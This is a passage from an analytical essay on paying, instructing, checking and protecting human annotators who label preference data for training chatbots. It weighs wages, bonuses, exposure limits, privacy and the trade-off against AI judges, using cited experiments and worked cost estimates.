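The factor is 6.25 at an error rate of 0.3 and 2.78 at 0.2. Cutting errors from 30% to 20% therefore lets a developer pay 2.25 times as much per label for the same total cost. A label that takes five minutes at $15 an hour costs $1.25, so the price could rise to $2.81.

The annotator's hourly wage may rise by much less than the pay per label. At five minutes per label, $2.81 per label comes to $33.75 an hour, but if more careful work takes ten minutes, it comes to only $16.88. The saving then pays for more time to think about each label, which may be why the labels improved.

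The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, that the developer can't find and remove bad labels, and that the extra money reduces the errors. It also assumes that there are many errors to remove. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 5% would justify paying only 27% more per label. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier research found more than 20% noise in many preference datasets, so error rates of 20% or more may be common. Some of that noise is probably genuine disagreement, which higher pay would not remove.

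The weakest assumption is that annotators' errors are independent. If most annotators tend to prefer longer answers, their errors are biased in the same direction, and buying more labels only reinforces the reward model's bias towards length.

### An experiment with clear rules and a bonus

*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023) tested whether clearer instructions and a bonus reduce errors, in an experiment with 307 people from the online platform Prolific. Each person looked at the same 100 photographs of building entrances and decided whether a wheelchair user could get in.

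The researchers randomly gave people one of three sets of instructions. The vague version required only that wheelchair users be able to enter without help. The detailed version ruled out steps, allowed doorsteps of up to 2 cm and required ramps to have a handrail. An incomplete version left out the height limit and the handrail. About half the participants could earn a £3 bonus on top of £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

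The last column of the table applies the formula above to these results, with 1 meaning no errors.

| Group | Correct answers | Seconds per image | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague instructions | 74.9% | 2.56 | 4.0 |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% | Similar to detailed rules | 3.5 |
| Detailed rules | 85.6% | 2.95 | 2.0 |
| No bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 | 3.1 |
| Bonus | 80.1% | 3.14 | 2.8 |

Detailed rules would halve the number of labels needed but add 15% to the time spent per image. The bonus would reduce the number of labels by only about 12%, while adding up to two-thirds to people's pay and 27% to their time. The bonus made a statistically clear difference only for people with detailed rules, who reached 86.7% accuracy when they could earn it. That makes sense, because a bonus doesn't help people know what counts as a correct answer.

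The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of rules. One of the researchers used the detailed rules to decide the correct answers, so only participants who were given those rules knew that a ramp without a handrail counted as a barrier. Laux and colleagues reply that they took the rules from German building codes and that people who had them still made mistakes. This is a good answer for wheelchair access, but no comparable standard defines a comforting reply to a grieving user. People with vague instructions also recognised most accessible entrances but correctly identified only about 60% of the inaccessible ones. The formula used to estimate the savings assumes random errors, so it gives only a rough idea of them.

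The "higher pay" in the paper's subtitle is a bonus for accuracy. Nobody in the experiment got a higher basic wage, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the £4.50 was for an hour or for the whole task, which took under five minutes. The results therefore can't show what would happen if a vendor raised pay from $2 an hour to $15.

Clear instructions helped the annotators too. Of those given detailed rules, 56% said the instructions had helped a lot, compared with 43% of those given the vague version. The group with detailed rules also reported trouble with fewer images, 14 on average instead of 18. The researchers' later commentary, *Better pay, clearer guidance* (Laux et al, 2025), argues that developers have an economic incentive to invest in both pay and instructions, but their experiment supports this much better for instructions. The case for a minimum wage has to rest mainly on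 fairness to annotators, and at these prices a minimum wage can be justified without a large gain in quality.

### Paying for measured quality

A bonus also needs a reliable measure of quality, and ten checks are too few to provide one. Someone who gets 75% of answers right has about a 53% chance of at least eight correct out of ten. Someone who gets 87% right still misses the bonus about one time in eight.

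Preferences are harder to check because many have no right answer. Liu and colleagues model an annotator who considers some comparisons carefully and flips a coin for the rest. If one answer is clearly better, an annotator who is careful 60% of the time will choose the worse one 20% of the time.

A developer could have experts judge some of an annotator's pairs and see how often they agree. In three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, experts would have to check roughly 100 to 500 pairs per annotator to tell careful people from careless ones, even under optimistic assumptions. If each annotator judges 1,000 pairs a week, the experts would be redoing much of the work. The fourth dataset, where most pairs had a clear winner, required fewer checks.

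Liu and colleagues propose showing annotators some pairs twice instead. In their simplest model, a fully careful person repeats every choice, while someone who is careful 80% of the time repeats 90%. This costs less than hiring experts and doesn't punish people for unusual opinions. But someone who always picks the longer answer would also repeat every choice, and honest people who change their minds would look careless. People in the small memory experiment repeated 68% of their choices, which under the simplest model would mean they were careful just 36% of the time. A vendor would therefore first need to know how often careful people contradict themselves on similar pairs.

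The developer then has to decide how pay depends on the score. A threshold pays the whole bonus above a certain score and nothing below it, while a sliding scale pays a little more for each additional consistent answer. Liu and colleagues prove that a sliding scale works better in their model when there are many checks. With four times as many checks, the developer's loss from not seeing quality directly falls to about a quarter under a sliding scale, but only to a little under half with a threshold. One reason is that a single unlucky result near a threshold can cost someone the whole bonus, and risk-averse people want more money to accept that risk.

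This result is mathematical and does not come from a trial with paid annotators, but it fits well with labour protection. A vendor could guarantee a living wage and add a supplement that rises with quality. Rejecting all the work after one failed check, or rejecting a whole batch as in China's standard, puts far more risk on people who may depend on each week's pay.

### Do strained annotators judge differently?

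Bad working conditions might also change which replies annotators prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under sustained stress may start to favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. A chatbot trained on their choices could then validate distressed users too readily and take too long to suggest help.

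They assume, for illustration, that annotators make 20% of the labels under strain, and that strain raises the chance that they choose the validating reply by 15 percentage points. A validating reply that would otherwise win half the time then wins 53% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this is a gap of 0.12 in the reward score. Training can amplify even a small gap. If the penalty for moving away from the original model has a strength of 0.1, the ideal trained model's odds of giving the validating reply over the alternative would be about 3.3 times the original model's.

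Collecting more labels would not fix this, because the shift is always in the same direction. Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data on real annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from safety annotation and content moderation, with much less about people who rank ordinary answers. Vendors could test the idea cheaply, since they already record who judged what and when. They could randomly assign annotators to do safety work before or after a set of ordinary comparisons, then check whether the order changes their choices. Until someone does this, protecting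 annotators' health is a much better reason to limit exposure than improving the model.

### Exposure limits and safety data

Developers need people to judge harmful material, at least in difficult cases, so a limit on exposure conflicts with demand for the data. Suppose a project needs two people to judge each of 30,000 safety comparisons, and each judgment takes five minutes. The work takes 5,000 hours. If people can do it for eight hours a day, 25 of them will finish in 25 working days. With a limit of two hours a day, the same schedule needs 100 people.

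The total hours spent on harmful material stay the same, so most of the extra cost is for recruitment and training. If each of the 75 additional people needs ten hours of paid training at $15 an hour, that adds $11,250, or 15%, to a wage bill of $75,000, which a developer can afford.

Whether the limit protects people depends on how exposure harms them. If harm rises steeply with daily hours on such material, 100 people working short shifts will suffer less in total than 25 working long ones. But if a few texts are enough to cause lasting distress, the limit exposes four times as many people to that risk. Regulators would be guessing at the right number of hours without studies that follow safety annotators over time.

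Vendors would also need other work for the remaining six hours. Ordinary comparisons are the obvious choice, but if strain from the safety work does affect people's judgement, it could then affect those comparisons too. Scheduling the ordinary comparisons before the safety work would avoid some of this.

Using AI judges for the clear cases would reduce annotators' exposure to harmful text more than any daily limit would. Annotators would then read only the texts that the AI judges rate differently or that the developer needs for checking the judges. These texts would probably be fewer but more difficult, so annotators would still need breaks, support and the right to stop.

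### Privacy and representation

A developer can't tell whose preferences a model reflects without knowing something about the annotators. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), the PRISM dataset includes annotators' employment, marital status and descriptions of their own values, and the Community dataset includes their political stance. Such details help researchers look for differences between groups, but together they can also identify a person.

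How much these differences matter seems to depend on the task. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people chose the better of two actions in everyday scenarios, with ten people for each scenario. Every demographic group the researchers recorded chose actions that showed a given trait about equally often. This is evidence that who annotates does not have a large effect, though groups with similar averages can still disagree about individual scenarios.

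*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) notes that other research has found that individual annotators often differ more than demographic groups do. A developer can't represent young women in Nigeria by hiring one of them. Recording the annotator's ethnicity or age with every label may therefore not improve representation enough to justify the loss of privacy.

A separate panel would be a better compromise. A developer could pay 1,000 volunteers, with their explicit consent, to answer detailed questions about themselves and judge the same few hundred pairs. The developer would know only everyone else's language, country and relevant qualifications. The vendor could keep the panel's personal details and give the developer results for groups large enough to hide individuals.

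The developer would also want to know which labels came from the same person, because that reveals how much individuals differ. Giving each person a random number would be enough, but thousands of comparisons linked to one number form a detailed profile of that person's opinions. The vendor should use new numbers for each project and delete the list that links numbers to names once it has paid everyone and resolved any complaints.

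### Uniform rules and genuine disagreement

The clear rules that worked so well for wheelchair access could distort data on matters of taste. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short message of condolence and 40% prefer a long one. If the instructions require annotators to choose the short one, the data will show almost complete agreement. The model will learn that hardly anyone wants a long message, and an inspector who looks only at agreement will consider the data excellent. Laux and colleagues also warn against rules where different views are valuable.

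Leaving out the rules also causes a problem. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text formatting. If some annotators reward brevity and others reward detail, nothing in the content consistently predicts their choices, so the model learns whatever features happen to correlate with them.

The researchers got better results by having a model write down the preference behind each comparison, such as a user's wish for a brief answer. A developer can then keep both opinions when people disagree, without teaching the model a contradiction. The developer can also train on the individual votes, which preserves a 60–40 split.

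Regulators should therefore set accuracy targets only for labels with a right answer. For the rest, they could ask developers to report how much annotators disagreed and how they handled the minority's votes. Lambert lists it as an open question whether to treat a given disagreement as noise or as a signal, and nobody has settled how many people it takes to represent a population.

### Vetting, speed and a broad pool

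Careful vetting takes time that developers often don't have. According to Lambert, developers have to book annotators weeks ahead for popular fields such as mathematics and code. If identity checks and tests delay the start further, the model may have changed by the time the labels arrive, making the labels less useful.

Paying applicants for entry tests would give vendors a reason to keep workers longer and reuse their test results, which would also help the next project start sooner. If an hour-long test pays $15 and one applicant in four passes, each successful recruit costs the vendor $60. That adds $6 to each hour of work on a ten-hour project, but 30 cents an hour if the recruit works 200 hours.

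Tests can narrow the pool of annotators as well as improve it. A mathematics test improves the data by rejecting people who can't solve equations, but rejecting people who disagree with an expert about which joke is funnier mostly selects people who share the expert's sense of humour. Strict demands for passports or degrees can also exclude people whose opinions the developer needs. Tests for preference work should check whether people understand the task and read the answers, without judging their taste.

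### Would developers switch to AI feedback?

An AI judgement costs about a cent, so raising the price of a human label from $1.25 to $2.81 would take it from about 125 times the price of an AI judgement to about 280 times. A developer who cared only about price would already have switched to AI. Those who still pay people mostly do so because they think human labels add something, so a moderate rise in wages is unlikely to make them switch.

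In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the agreement rate on one measure was 75% when language models labelled the data alone, 87% when people also curated it, and 93% when the system also retrieved similar examples. On a second measure, the rates were 63%, 77% and 84%.

Higher wages would have more effect on easy comparisons, where human labels add less. Developers that already divide the work between people and models would send fewer pairs to people. A developer that kept its budget at $125,000 could buy about 44,000 human labels at $2.81 each, instead of 100,000. Large developers could easily afford to raise the budget, but some would probably use AI judges for more of the comparisons instead. Nobody seems to have measured how a wage floor or any other rule on annotation affects the choice between human and AI labels.

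General annotators in low-wage countries would lose the most, because they do many of the tasks that models can take over and have few alternatives that pay as well. With a fixed budget, raising pay from $2 to $15 an hour would fund only 13% of the original hours. Annotators who kept their jobs would be far better off, but the rest would lose this income. Raising pay gradually would give developers less reason to replace people suddenly, and governments or buyers could help those who lose work train for better-paid tasks.

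Some chatbot users could lose too, because AI judges don't represent everyone equally. In *TaP* (2025), people and models agreed on about 80% of a sample of 300 comparisons, and on 90% in the best case. The models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the rate among people. That consistency is convenient for training, but it may remove some real differences in what people prefer.

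It is hard to predict whose opinions would disappear. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* cites a finding that models lean towards White and younger people's views by default. But *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), which compared small models with human annotators in content moderation, found that the pattern varied between models. On one dataset, a small Llama model was closer to annotators aged 30 to 50 and to those from the Indian cultural sphere, while a small Qwen model was closer to those aged 18 to 30 and to those from Arab cultures. Both models were closer to men. A developer that changed its AI judge might therefore unknowingly change whose preferences it trains on.

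Developers could also rely more on ratings from their own users. *Users as Annotators* proposes finding the careful ones by showing people answers from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often than inattentive users, who choose at random. This would be much cheaper than paying annotators. But a careful user with unusual taste could look inattentive, and the developer would then give less weight to the kind of opinion that a broad pool is meant to include.

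Rules that applied only to human labels would give developers another reason to avoid using them. A better rule would require developers to check and document all labels, whether people or models made them, and to compare any AI judge with a varied group of paid annotators. A test set of 5,000 comparisons, with an hour of work on each, would cost $75,000 at $15 an hour. Even a small developer could usually afford that, and people would still do some of the work where AI judges are most likely to be wrong.
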